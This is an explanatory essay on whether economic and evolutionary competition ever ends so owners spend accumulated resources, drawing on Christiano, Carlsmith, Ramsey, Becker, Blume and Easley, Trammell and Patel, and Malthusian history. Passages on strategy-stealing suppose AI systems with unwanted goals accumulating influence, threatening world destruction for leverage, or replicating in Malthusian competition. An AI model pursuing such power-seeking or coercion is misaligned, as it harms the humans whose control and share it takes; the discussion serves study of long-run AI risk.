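# Does competition ever end, so that accumulated resources are spent on what their owners value?

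## The claim that growth ends in spending, and the argument against it

Anyone who owns something can use it up or use it to get more. A farmer can eat the whole harvest or sow part of it on new land, and a company can pay its shareholders or build another factory. Over time, those who keep sowing and building tend to own most of the land and factories. Economists have long asked whether such owners ever enjoy what they have accumulated. People writing about the far future now ask the same question about owners that may be states, machines or whole civilizations.

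An *expander* is an agent that uses its resources to gain more resources before using them for anything else. Its *valued ends* are the things it wants for their own sake, not because they help it grow or defend itself. *Spending*, or consumption, means using resources on valued ends, so that they no longer serve growth or defence. Holding a banquet counts as spending, but giving a farmhand the food he needs to keep working mostly does not.

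People disagree about what happens once the expanders own nearly everything. Some argue that growth must eventually stop, and that owners will then spend their savings on what they value because they have nothing more to gain from saving. Others argue that no owner can safely stop investing first, because anyone who does will fall behind rivals who continue.

### Growing now in order to spend later

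In *Why might the future be good?*, Paul Christiano (2013) argued against the familiar view that evolutionary competition removes every motive except self-interest. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first begins by making people happy, the second can take over everything else. The first does better to gather resources as its rival does, or to join others in stopping the rival, so that it keeps a share to spend later. Both agents therefore behave alike during the growth phase, and selection for growth favours neither.

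On this account, selection favours patience. Patient investors earn more and end up with more of the wealth. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and people who care how their country will be governed in a hundred years will use their political influence on that instead of on this year's victories. In economists' terms, the winners have a low discount rate, meaning that they value later benefits almost as much as present ones. Models of capital with patient and impatient owners support the same conclusion. Christiano added that people's wishes about the distant future are mostly benevolent, and concluded that the future would probably be good.

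History does not look much like this, and Christiano offered two reasons. The first is that animals, including humans, rarely plan far ahead, so the lineages that spread were those whose members happened to enjoy things that lead to spreading. Similarly, organisations that value expansion for itself expand readily, while others struggle to expand as a means to their aims without compromising those aims. The second reason is value drift, the gradual change of goals from one generation to the next. Parents cannot copy their values into their children, and a charitable foundation has to hire staff, with each new cohort pulling it back towards the values of the people available.

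Christiano expected both obstacles to weaken if people learned to build organisations or machines that plan over long ranges and pass on their goals intact. That is a demanding condition, and a reader questioned it in the comments, in an exchange that did not settle the matter. Christiano answered that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it first won some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. The reader replied that the goal-preserving systems people could build in time might be too inefficient to survive among rivals of other designs, even if they would do fine without rivals.

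### Copying a rival's methods

The patient agent must be able to match whatever its rivals do to grow. Christiano (2019) named this condition in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Strategy-stealing means copying a rival's best method of gaining resources while keeping one's own goals. The term comes from the mathematics of games. In a board game such as Hex, where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could open with any move and then use the same method.

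In Christiano's own example, AI systems with goals nobody wanted control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans are divided into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each group ends up with as much as the AI, and humans keep 99% of the total. Christiano credits this step to Jessica Taylor. The argument requires the influence to be flexible, so that its holders can decide later what to do with it. Some ways of gaining influence easily meet this condition, such as making money, which an AI that serves its owner can do exactly as a rogue AI does, with the proceeds going to the owner.

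Other methods are harder to copy, and Christiano listed eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. A faction with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, a threat the other 99% cannot imitate. An agent that does not care how it gets resources may gain them faster than one with scruples. Christiano concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to use as a working approximation.

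Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, is less comfortable with the approximation. Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. In a wasteful race, such as an arms race, an agreement to slow down could leave everyone better off. When strategy-stealing fails, one side has an advantage that the other cannot copy without giving up what it cares about, and the favoured side may have no reason to make an agreement. The extreme case is an agent that wants only to expand, sometimes called a locust.

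One modest-looking advantage on Carlsmith's list is that an agent that does not mind what its successors want need not spend resources preventing value drift. Machines could prevent drift with few resources. Guive Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that advanced AI systems could preserve a detailed record of their values through digital error correction, need not age, and might return to an earlier state if their goals had shifted. But prevention would still take some resources, and the case against the optimistic claim depends on the effects of small, lasting differences.

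### A reply to Christiano, and a model of shares

In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) reconstructed Christiano's argument as three premises and argued against each. The premises are that the people who care most about the future will have the most influence over it, that their values are decent by Christiano's standards, and that a future shaped mainly by them will go well.

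Against the second premise, Crawford observes that fanatics care about the future too. The argument uses the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which the group grows, and f̄ is the average rate across all groups. A group gains share when it grows faster than average. In Crawford's example, patient people with good values start at 1% of the population and grow at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else grows at 1. The patient group reaches 10% within five years and 60% within ten. Crawford then adds a fanatical group that starts at 0.2% and grows at 1.8. With the fanatics included, the patient group's share peaks at just over 20% and then falls, while the fanatics' share keeps rising.

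The result depends on the fanatics staying ahead, which Crawford concedes is rather implausible. In another run, ten fanatical groups take turns growing fastest. At each step, one grows at a rate of 2 and the other nine at 0.8. The well-meaning group grows steadily at 1.5 and can come to outnumber them, even though some fanatical group is always growing faster.

None of this undermines the claim that growth ends in spending. A fanatic who wins and then builds the society they want has still spent resources on what they value, even if Christiano doesn't value it. Crawford's objection to the first premise is more of a problem for the claim. People who think hard about the far future may hesitate to take drastic steps, because they see how much could go wrong and doubt their own values more. Meanwhile, someone with short-term aims may reshape an institution for personal advantage and change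 the next century by accident. The optimistic claim depends on patient agents growing as fast as they can, and an agent that hesitates does not. Crawford doesn't estimate how much hesitation slows growth, and concludes only that nobody should be confident either way.

### The treadmill argument

The same arithmetic works for wealth. Two owners start equal and earn the same yearly return. One spends 1% of its wealth each year and the other spends nothing. Because both earn the same return, it cancels out, and after *t* years the spender's share of their combined wealth is

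0.99ᵗ / (1 + 0.99ᵗ)

That comes to 27% after a century, 12% after two, and about 0.7% after five. The treadmill argument is that spending always lowers an agent's future share while rivals invest, so no one can ever stop competing without falling behind. An agent's *slack* is the resources it can spend on what it values without losing its position. If the argument is right, slack is always zero.

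With a return of 3% a year, the spender is about 17,000 times richer after 500 years than when it began, even after its spending. But it has fallen behind the other owner, which matters if the two bid for the same land or if the larger can attack the smaller. Otherwise, the spender may reasonably not mind being behind.

Stronger versions of the worry add reproduction. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge describes the fear that AI systems able to copy themselves very quickly would fall into Malthusian competition, multiplying until they used up any surplus, and that values that don't help them survive would disappear. Assadi sketches the same process in space, where agents that use resources for anything besides making more of themselves might gradually lose out to agents that only reproduce.

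Christiano had seen part of the problem. The last of the eleven failures he lists is that people care about things other than long-run influence. Suppose an AI with 1% of the world's resources spends all of it on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of their 99%. The AI then ends up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano called this a "one-time advantage" and thought the majority might recover the loss, for instance by taxing savers. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, answered that even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the universe's potential value.

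A one-time tenfold loss is still much milder than a loss that compounds every year. Christiano gets the milder result by counting only people's long-term wishes. People spend the share of their resources meant for near-term wishes, but they save all of the share meant for long-term wishes until the competition is over, so that share keeps pace once the rest is spent. Both sides can accept that anyone who spends during the competition falls behind, but they disagree about whether the competition ever ends.

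Competition need not last forever to do harm, but the gap in growth rates does need to persist. Crawford proves that the slower-growing of two groups has a share that shrinks towards zero, assuming that growth rates depend on the make-up of the population and not on the date. If the gap fades over time, the slower group can keep a lasting share. For example, if a spender and its rival start out equal, and the spender's yearly disadvantage starts at 1% and halves every fifty years because the rival is running out of things to invest in, the spender's share settles at just under a third.

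Some income can't be reinvested, so spending it doesn't reduce the owner's share of resources. Imagine two owners, each with a spring that yields 100 litres of water a day. The water does not keep, cannot buy a second spring, and is useless as a weapon. One owner drinks it, bathes in it and waters roses, while the other tries to save it and watches it go stale. Five hundred years later, each still has half of the supply. If water can also be used to hire guards, and each owner has to give them 20 litres a day to be safe, each has 80 litres left to use as they like.

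### What decides a particular case

Four questions separate the compounding fortune from the spring, and they apply equally to a farming village and to a galaxy.

1. Does spending now lower one's later share? It does when the owner could have reinvested the resource or turned it against a rival.
2. How much must the owner keep for defence? This defensive reserve is the part of its resources that an agent must keep ready to deter or defeat attack. It may be a sliver or nearly everything, and if rivals keep arming it can grow without anyone wanting it to.
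3. Is there a date after which waiting gains nothing? While savings still grow, a sufficiently patient owner always has a reason to hold on for another year, and an owner who reasons that way every year never spends.
4. Does the holder want to spend at all? Carlsmith notes that agents which come to value power or growth for its own sake may gain an edge, so a long contest could leave the resources with owners who have no other use for them.

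Writers have proposed four ways the competition could end. A physical ceiling would stop growth, because there is only so much energy to capture and only so much that anyone can do with it. On a closed frontier, every reachable resource would already have an owner, so no one could get ahead by claiming more. A singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-maker at the top that no rival can threaten, could also end the competition, though Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, thinks it unclear whether such a structure or Darwinian competition will decide the future. Finally, defence that took few resources would let an owner ignore its rivals, much as the Andaman Islanders could keep hunting and gathering while no farming people had the ships to reach them.

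Assadi also warns about two of these. Safety behind strong defences may come only to those who have been willing to forgo consumption for a very long time. A ceiling on total wealth does not guarantee that anyone has resources to spare, because income per head can fall back to subsistence if population keeps growing after wealth stops growing.

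## Economies in which the most patient owner ends up with all the capital

The two owners in the treadmill argument earned the same return however much they saved, but in a whole economy the return depends on saving. As machines and factories multiply, each new one usually adds less output than the one before, and the interest rate falls. In the models economists have used to study this for almost a century, impatient owners lose their capital, often all of it, much as the treadmill argument predicts. But the owner who ends up with the capital eventually stops accumulating more and consumes the income from it.

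### Ramsey's conjecture and Becker's proof

Frank Ramsey described this outcome on the last two pages of *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). He imagined families that live for ever, each with its own constant discount rate. Labour is fixed, so national income depends only on the stock of capital, and the interest rate equals the income added by one more unit of capital. Each family needs at least a subsistence income to live, and some finite income would give it the greatest satisfaction it can conceive of, which Ramsey called bliss.

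A family with a discount rate below the interest rate gains by waiting, so it saves, and its spending rises until it reaches bliss. A family with a discount rate above the interest rate spends its capital and then borrows, until the interest on its debts leaves it barely enough to live on. Society ends up divided into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Suppose there are 100 families, and each needs 10 a year for bliss or 1 for subsistence. If 20 families are thrifty, they receive 200 of a national income of 280.

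Later economists mostly dropped the idea of bliss and assumed that people always want more. Thrifty families then keep saving, which pushes the interest rate below one family's discount rate after another until it settles at that of the most patient family, which by then owns all the capital. Becker (1980) proved this version, known as Ramsey's conjecture, in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*.

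In a stationary state, where nothing changes from year to year, a household keeps the same capital only if the interest rate equals its discount rate. If the interest rate were higher than the most patient household's discount rate, that household would save more, and the economy would not be stationary. The interest rate must therefore equal the lowest discount rate, and at that rate every other household prefers to spend what it has.

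Becker assumed that discount rates never change and that households cannot borrow against their future wages, a restriction that *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* describes as standard in this kind of model. Because of this restriction, the less patient households end up with no capital but keep their whole wage. If they could borrow, they would pledge their future wages to the most patient household and fall towards subsistence, like Ramsey's improvident families.

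The result also depends on the other assumptions. Ramsey considered a case in which people care nothing for their heirs. Each saves when young and spends everything before dying, so people with different discount rates hold capital at the same time. Hayashi discusses models in which patience can change. If households become less patient as they grow richer, the richest household may slow its saving before it owns everything. Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* models economies in which new households keep arriving with no wealth. In some of these economies the most patient households still own all the capital, but in others less patient households keep some.

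In Becker's model, households treat the interest rate as beyond their control. That is reasonable for one saver among millions, but not for a household that owns all the capital, because each new factory it builds lowers the return on those it already has. Such a household would build fewer factories than in the model, which would keep the interest rate above its own discount rate, and perhaps high enough for less patient households to hold some capital too.

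### Patience and accurate beliefs

The households in these models know what is going to happen, but real owners have to bet on it and can lose a fortune through bad predictions as well as through spending. Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied this in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992). When all their traders save the same share of wealth, the winner is the one who invests to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, known as the Kelly rule. A trader with perfectly accurate beliefs can lose to a mistaken one whose portfolio happens to be closer to that rule.

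Alvaro Sandroni let traders choose how much to save, in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000). Attitudes to risk then no longer decide who survives. Among equally patient traders, those who predict best end up with the wealth. Blume and Easley extended the analysis in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), which shows how patience and accuracy combine. For events that repeat independently, such as yearly coin tosses, each trader has a survival index:

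ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here β is the value a trader puts today on one unit of benefit a year from now, p is the true probability of each outcome, and q is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum over all outcomes measures how wrong the trader's beliefs are, and is zero if they are accurate. The trader with the highest index survives, and the consumption of every trader with a lower index shrinks towards zero.

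The index follows from how traders buy claims on possible futures. Each trader buys claims on every future until the last claim is worth its price to them, and they value a claim less if they discount the future heavily or think that future unlikely. A trader who keeps assigning low probabilities to what actually happens therefore repeatedly ends up in futures for which they bought few claims. Suppose a patient owner discounts the future at 1% a year and believes that a fair coin, flipped once a year, lands heads 60% of the time. This mistake has the same effect on the owner's survival as raising their discount rate by about 2 percentage points, to 3%. They outlast an owner with accurate beliefs who discounts at 4% but lose to one who discounts at 2%.

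This requires a limit on the economy's total resources and complete markets, in which traders can buy a claim on any event. Blume and Easley found that in incomplete markets, traders with wrong beliefs can survive and even displace those with accurate beliefs. For example, someone who wrongly expects high returns may save more.

Growth can also keep the most patient owner from winning. In a growing economy, people expect to be richer later, which gives them a reason to spend now. This reason is stronger the faster extra consumption loses its value to them, which economists measure with a number γ that also measures aversion to risk in the standard models. To keep pace with an economy growing at rate g, an owner with discount rate ρ needs an interest rate of ρ + γg, and the owner who needs the lowest rate ends up with all the capital. Suppose growth is 2% a year. An owner with a discount rate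 of 1% and a γ of 3 needs 7%, while one with a discount rate of 3% and a γ of 1 needs only 5%, so the less patient owner wins for as long as growth continues.

### What the winner does with the capital

In the economies of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley, goods arrive each year like fruit from an orchard. Nobody can store the fruit or plant more trees, so people eat the whole crop every year, even while ownership of the orchard passes to a single owner. The treadmill argument is right about shares of ownership in these economies, but all the goods are still consumed.

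Capital that wears out makes a harder test, because its owner has to keep replacing it. Suppose that a third of output goes to the owners of capital, that 5% of the capital wears out each year, and that population and technology have stopped changing. In the stationary state, capital must earn the most patient owner's discount rate plus enough to cover wear. The share of output that goes into replacement is then

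s = αδ / (ρ + δ)

where α is capital's share of output, δ is the rate of wear and ρ is the owner's discount rate.

| Owner's discount rate | Share of output saved | Share left to the owner of capital | Share going to wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 18.5% | 14.8% | 66.7% |
| 1% | 27.8% | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Close to zero | 33.3% | Close to zero | 66.7% |

All of the saving goes into replacing worn-out machines. The owner spends everything else the capital earns and still keeps all the capital, because no rival wants to hold any at that interest rate. Even with almost perfect patience, people consume two thirds of output, although part of that only keeps workers alive.

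The last row shows the golden rule, the saving rate that gives the greatest consumption the economy can sustain. As the owner becomes more patient, the extra capital raises wages and drives the net return towards zero, so most of the benefit goes to the workers. A very patient owner who wants that consumption also needs a claim on the wages, for instance from having lent against them.

Saving more than this would be pointless for anyone who wants to consume. At a saving rate of 50%, the economy would have 84% more capital than under the golden rule and 22% more output, but 8% less consumption, because half of output would go on upkeep. The capital would earn only a third of output, so its owner would have to cover the rest of the upkeep out of wages. A locust might do so gladly, and so might an owner who feared invasion and thought 84% more industry well worth an 8% cut in consumption. The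 models in this section assume that nobody can take another's property by force. Without that assumption, the winner may not be free to stop accumulating.

### Why patient owners have not won already

In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asks why very patient owners don't already hold most of the world's wealth, as one might expect if patience wins. Financial returns have long stayed well above the growth rate of the economy, which suggests that people heavily discount the future. A nation, religion or family with a longer view could have bought influence over the future cheaply, but few seem to have tried.

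Hanson offers three explanations. The first is that genes still set our patience. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so a parent whose wants evolved by natural selection discounts the future by about half per generation, or roughly 2.8% a year if a generation lasts 25 years. The second is that people are bad at long-range planning, and groups have learned not to trust them with it. Hanson favours the third, that cultures learn slowly. They have found ways to invest in the distant future in a few areas, such as religious conversion, but have no general method for making long-term plans or getting people to carry them out.

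Fortunes also tend not to last long enough for the most patient owner to end up with all the capital. A commenter on *A rational altruist punch in the stomach*, a post about leaving money to grow for thousands of years, cites an estimate that 99% of organisations die within a century. This implies a risk of about 4.5% a year, enough to remove much of the advantage of a low discount rate. The commenter points to the waqfs, perpetual charities in the Islamic world. There must have been many thousands of them, but very few survived or increased their endowments.

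In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson predicts that our descendants will take much longer views and argues that this will leave them less free to do as they like. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can make art and fall in love without working or even eating, but planning for a decade requires holding down a job. Similarly, a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the year but may not survive several decades.

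Hanson's firm disappears because its customers go elsewhere. An owner in Becker's economy who falls behind loses capital only by choosing to spend it, and still has a wage afterwards. More patience makes Hanson's competitors struggle harder, but it also brings Becker's winner closer to the golden rule, where most output goes to consumption. How much freedom owners lose by being patient therefore depends on whether those who fall behind have less or cease to exist.

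### When machines replace labour

The figure of two thirds comes from labour's share of output. If machines could do all the work, that share might vanish, and following the golden rule would mean saving nearly all output. With a capital share of 95% and the same 5% wear, an owner with a 1% discount rate would save 79% of output instead of 28%, and the golden-rule saving rate would be 95%.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that advanced AI and robotics will eventually bring about something like this. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think the claim was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital made labour scarcer relative to capital and raised wages. Extra tools were of little use without more people to use them. But robots that can operate, repair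 and build other robots stay useful as they multiply, and the share of income going to their owners rises towards 100%.

A family that squandered its fortune could then no longer recover by working. Trammell and Patel expect the world to end up with those who start out richest, save most, invest by something close to the Kelly rule and can bind their heirs to do the same. One of their remedies is a minimum rate of spending for individuals, like the 5% of assets that American foundations generally have to spend each year. This would stop anyone from getting ahead by refusing to spend. One reader replied that AI systems would end up owning the capital, because they would know more than humans about new kinds of investment. In Blume and Easley's terms, the AI systems' more accurate beliefs could outweigh the patience of human heirs.

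If capital's share reached 100%, there might be no stationary state. Suppose that machines produce a quarter of their own value each year and wear out at 5%. An owner with a 1% discount rate, who values each doubling of consumption equally, would spend 1% of its wealth a year, or 4% of output. Its wealth and spending would both grow at 19% a year, but the wealth of a rival who spent a smaller share would grow faster, and the interest rate would not fall to stop this divergence. Spending would also permanently lower the whole economy's growth rate. Tom Holden similarly argues, in a comment in Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026), that taxing capital lowers the level of output in today's economy but would lower the growth rate where capital is almost the only input.

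Critics doubt that the economy would reach that point. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), written before the essay, calls growth from capital alone a knife-edge case, because even slightly diminishing returns would end it. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) replies to Trammell and Patel that capital's share could stop rising at 70% or 80%. For it to approach 100% while labour still had some value, the return on capital would have to stay above the rate owners require for waiting plus the rate at which capital loses value to wear and obsolescence, however much capital accumulated. If new models made old machines lose 30% of their value a year, and owners required 3% for waiting, each additional machine would always have to earn more than 33% a year.

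Both objections are sound, but they may do little to free resources for what owners value. Suppose an economy starts with capital worth three years' output, and its owner discounts the future at 1% a year. If capital's share of income is 95%, the capital stock would have to grow more than 200-trillion-fold before the economy reached its stationary state. If the share is one third, it would have to grow about 2.5-fold. Rapid obsolescence would stop accumulation sooner, but more output would then go to replacing capital. If 30% of capital wore out each year, the owner in the 95% case would have to spend 92% of output on replacement to keep the stock constant.

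Fixed inputs such as land and energy offer a better way out. Natural resources now earn about 5% of world income. Trammell and Patel expect that share to stay low for a long time, but presume that it will eventually rise to 100% as technology matures and solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Capital's share would then fall towards zero, and so would the golden-rule saving rate. If capital earned only 10% of output and wore out at the original 5% rate, an owner with a 1% discount rate would save about 8%.

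Most income would then be economic rent, which Korinek and Lockwood (2026) define as a return above what it takes to induce an activity. A landlord can spend the rent on a field without making the field smaller, just as the owner of the spring could drink its water. Patient buyers might still acquire all the land, because impatient owners would sell it to them. But once every field had solar panels, the buyers could not use the rent to make more land, and could do little with most of the rent except spend it.

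## Living standards in farming societies before industry

Landlords already lived on rent in medieval Europe and China, where land was the main fixed input and output grew very slowly. World population rose by only about 0.1% a year between the first farms and the Industrial Revolution, according to Wu (2015) in *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?*, and most economists believe that income per head hardly rose. Most farmers had little slack, which suggests that a halt in growth is not enough to provide it. The usual explanation comes from Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman and economist who argued in 1798 that population grows until it has used up any gain.

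### How population absorbs a better harvest

Malthus's argument depends on two conditions. The first is that people raise more surviving children when they are better off, either because they marry younger and have more children or because fewer of their children die. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era* uses the standard names for these effects, the preventive check for births and the positive check for deaths. The second condition is that each person produces less when more people work the same land.

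There is then one level of income at which births equal deaths. If income is above that level, population grows and income falls. If income is below it, population shrinks and income recovers. Economists call this a Malthusian equilibrium. Better technology raises income at first, but population then grows until income is back where it started.

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, put this into two equations:

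y = (AX / L)^α  and  n = γy / ρ

Here y is income per adult, A is the level of technology, X is the amount of land and L is the number of adults. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly crowding lowers income. Each adult raises n surviving children, spending a share γ of income on them at a cost of ρ per child. For simplicity, every child has one parent, so population is steady when n is 1. This happens when income equals ρ/γ, regardless of the amount of land or the level of technology.

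In a hypothetical valley with 1,000 adults and an α of one half, parents spend 40% of their income on children. Raising a child takes 4 sacks of grain, so the equilibrium income is 10 sacks. Then someone invents a plough that has the same effect on output as doubling the land.

| Generation | Adults | Income per adult, in sacks | Surviving children per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plough | 1,000 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
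| First with the plough | 1,000 | 14.1 | 1.41 |
| Second | 1,414 | 11.9 | 1.19 |
| Third | 1,682 | 10.9 | 1.09 |
| Fourth | 1,834 | 10.4 | 1.04 |
| Eventually | 2,000 | 10.0 | 1.00 |

The harvest doubles from 10,000 sacks to 20,000, and all the increase goes to feeding twice as many people. A plague that killed half of the original 1,000 adults would raise each survivor's income to the same 14.1 sacks, and their descendants' income would fall back just as fast.

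Nobody in the valley is saving, and parents want the children they raise, so in one sense the whole harvest is spent on what people value. But an adult who spent all 10 sacks on things other than children would leave no heirs, and the neighbours' children would take over the land. This is the treadmill argument with children in place of capital. It also means that the times of plenty come before the land fills up. *The Invisible Cliff* (Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder, 2014) models farmers settling a new habitat. At first they have surplus food, sometimes for a long time. Hunger then sets in over a brief transition, after which mortality stays higher and fertility lower indefinitely. A larger habitat only postpones the change.

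### Evidence from 1500 and from English wages

Ashraf and Galor tested the theory by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. A dense population might speed up invention, so they needed a measure of technology that population density could not have affected. They used the time since people in each country's present territory took up farming, because early farmers had a head start in writing, metalworking and transport.

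Among the 31 countries with income estimates for 1500, those with a 1% longer history of farming had, on average, 1.34% more people per square kilometre but only 0.16% more income per head, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. Land that was 1% more productive supported 0.58% more people, with 0.04% more income each. Results for the two earlier dates were similar.

With so few countries, the margin of error is wide, and the true figure for income could be as high as about 0.4%. A country that had farmed for twice as long would then be about a third richer, as well as two and a half times as crowded. The income estimates, which come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, are also a weak point. Wu suspects that Maddison assumed Malthus was right when filling gaps in the records. Ashraf and Galor reply that the estimates vary considerably between countries, and that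 their results barely change when they give less weight to countries with identical figures.

England has much better records. Gregory Clark assembled a series of real wages for unskilled building workers going back to the thirteenth century, and *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) compares it with population. Between 1300 and 1450, the Black Death of 1348 and later plagues cut the population by half, and wages rose substantially. Over the next 150 years the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630, both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels.

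Bouscasse and colleagues estimate from the change between the 1340s and the 1360s that each 1% fall in population raised wages by about 0.7%. On that estimate, halving the population would raise wages by about 60%. Landlords tried to stop wages from rising, and a statute of 1351 capped them at their pre-plague level, but they had risen strongly by the 1360s.

The gain lasted much longer than in the valley, where each generation closes half the gap. This was partly because plague kept returning and partly because higher incomes did little to speed up population growth in England. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the population needed more than a century to recover half of a loss. In the meantime, people may have taken some of the gain as free time. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate that the number of days worked per year dropped sharply after the Black Death and stayed below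 its old level until the early seventeenth century, though an earlier estimate by Clark and a co-author found much smaller changes. Those free days were slack that lasted for generations, but they existed only because half the population had died.

Newer national accounts suggest that incomes in some countries were rising long before industry. Wu cites estimates that output per head doubled in England between 1270 and 1700 and almost tripled in the Netherlands between 1000 and 1500, which in both cases is slow growth of about 0.2% a year. In the same estimates, Italy and Spain stagnated or declined. Bouscasse and colleagues date England's growth later, finding no productivity growth before 1600 and about 2% a decade from then until 1800.

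More working days per year might explain why output per head rose faster than daily wages after 1600. But if Humphries and Weisdorf are right that people worked about as many days a year in 1600 as in 1300, this cannot explain a rise in output per head relative to daily wages between those dates. For those three centuries, at least one of the series is probably wrong, or income other than wages grew a good deal.

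The national accounts, if they are right, do not support the view that a halt in growth brings slack. In Bouscasse and colleagues' model of this kind of economy, growth creates slack because wages stay above their no-growth level only while productivity keeps rising and population has to keep catching up. They estimate that doubling incomes raised population growth by just 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, so productivity growth of 2% a decade could eventually hold wages at roughly 1.5 to 2.4 times their no-growth level. If productivity growth then stopped, wages would slowly fall back over several centuries.

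### Later marriages and fewer births

Population can stop growing at an income above starvation level. Suppose people in the valley marry later and spend 30% of their income on children instead of 40%. Births then match deaths at 13.3 sacks per adult instead of 10, and about 560 adults live there instead of 1,000. Income stays at this higher level as long as the custom lasts.

Late marriage kept births down in north-west Europe. In 1965 the demographer John Hajnal drew a line from St Petersburg to Trieste. West of it, women typically married in their mid-twenties and a tenth or more never married, while to the east almost all women married, and much younger. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth estimate that the western pattern cut births by about a third between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries. They trace its spread to the Black Death, which left so much spare land that farmers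 switched from grain to livestock. Livestock farms hired young women as servants, who had to stay single to keep their jobs.

Historians dispute how much prosperity the pattern of late marriage explains. Tracy Dennison and Sheilagh Ogilvie found that the places with the most extreme version of the pattern tended to stagnate. That counts against late marriage as a cause of growth, but slack requires only comfort, which a society can have without growing.

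Higher death rates have the same effect as fewer births, so dirty wells or frequent wars would also leave the valley with fewer, better-fed people. High wages before industry therefore do not always mean that people had learned to control their numbers.

### What the landowners took

Average incomes in these societies were often well above the minimum needed to stay alive. Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011), in *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, set that minimum at a deliberately low 300 dollars a year in 1990 prices. By their figures, the average income in England was about 2.1 times the minimum in 1290 and 4.7 times in 1688, so just over half of all income in 1290, and nearly four fifths in 1688, was beyond what people needed for bare survival.

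Much of the income above subsistence went to a few people. To measure how much, Milanovic and colleagues asked how unequal a society could be without starving anyone. In their example, 100 people each need 10 units to live. If total income is 1,050 and 99 people get the minimum, the last person can have 60. If total income is 2,000, that person can have 1,010, so a richer society has room for much more inequality.

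They then compared actual inequality with this maximum in 28 societies, from the Roman Empire in the year 14 to India in 1947. On average it reached 77% of the maximum, compared with 44% in the countries that now occupy roughly the same territories. England's figure fell from 69% in 1290 to 55% in 1759, then rose to 61% in 1801. The data are rough, since many come from contemporaries' lists of social classes and their typical incomes. The figure for Mughal India is 113%, which is possible only if the data are wrong or some people were temporarily living on less than the minimum.

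So there was a surplus, and landowners could keep it because property rights stopped everyone's children but their own from dividing it up. *The economics of early inequality* points out that when richer parents have more surviving children, a stable elite has to let some of them fall into the class below. Leaving the whole estate to the eldest son had this effect.

Landowners and rulers spent the surplus on palaces, servants, temples and cathedrals, and also on war, which took most of the revenue of many early modern kings. Measures of inequality do not distinguish spending on things valued for themselves, such as cathedrals, from spending that may have been for defense, such as castles. Wu describes a model by David Levine and Salvatore Modica in which the societies that survive are those whose rulers control the most resources for fighting. If that was the main reason rulers took so much,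 a large part of the surplus was never available to spend on what they valued, though the cathedrals suggest that some of it was.

### Foragers, farmers and luxuries

Following the geographer Jared Diamond, Wu argues that early farmers had less leisure and a less varied diet than their foraging ancestors, and went hungry more often when harvests failed.

The evidence on leisure is disputed. In the 1960s the anthropologist Richard Lee found that adult !Kung foragers in Botswana needed fewer than 20 hours a week to get their food. When he later included toolmaking and housework, the total was over 40 hours. In 2019 Mark Dyble and colleagues reported that Agta people in the Philippines who had taken up farming worked about ten hours a week longer than those who still mostly foraged. But recent foragers often live on land that farmers did not want, and many trade with farming neighbours, so they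 are an uncertain guide to life 12,000 years ago.

Wu argues that if farming made life worse, people still adopted it because refusing would not have helped. A band that kept foraging might live better for a while, but a farming group could feed more people on the same area and would eventually need more land. The farmers could then drive out the foragers, whom they outnumbered.

Wu uses the same reasoning to explain why farmers stayed poor, after first arguing that Malthus's own explanation fails. In Wu's example, people consume bread and flowers. Bread stands for anything that mainly increases population, and flowers for luxuries, which make life better without raising many more children. A better way of growing bread leads to more people, as in the valley. A better way of growing flowers simply gives everyone more flowers, and no extra people arrive to share them. In the long run, living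 standards should grow at the rate

β (g_B − g_A)

where β is the share of spending that goes on luxuries, g_B is the growth rate of productivity in making luxuries, and g_A is the growth rate in making bread. Even a small lead for luxuries would add up over ten thousand years.

Wu's English evidence supports the distinction. In the three centuries before 1800, cheaper barley and oats, the staples of the poor, accounted for nearly all of the effect of wages on births and deaths. These grains made up about a tenth of the economy, and other prices hardly affected population. New crops from overseas differed in the same way. Wu cites one estimate that tea, coffee and sugar had made the English better off by the equivalent of at least 16% of income by the late eighteenth century, and another that potatoes account for about a quarter of the Old World's population growth between 1700 and 1900.

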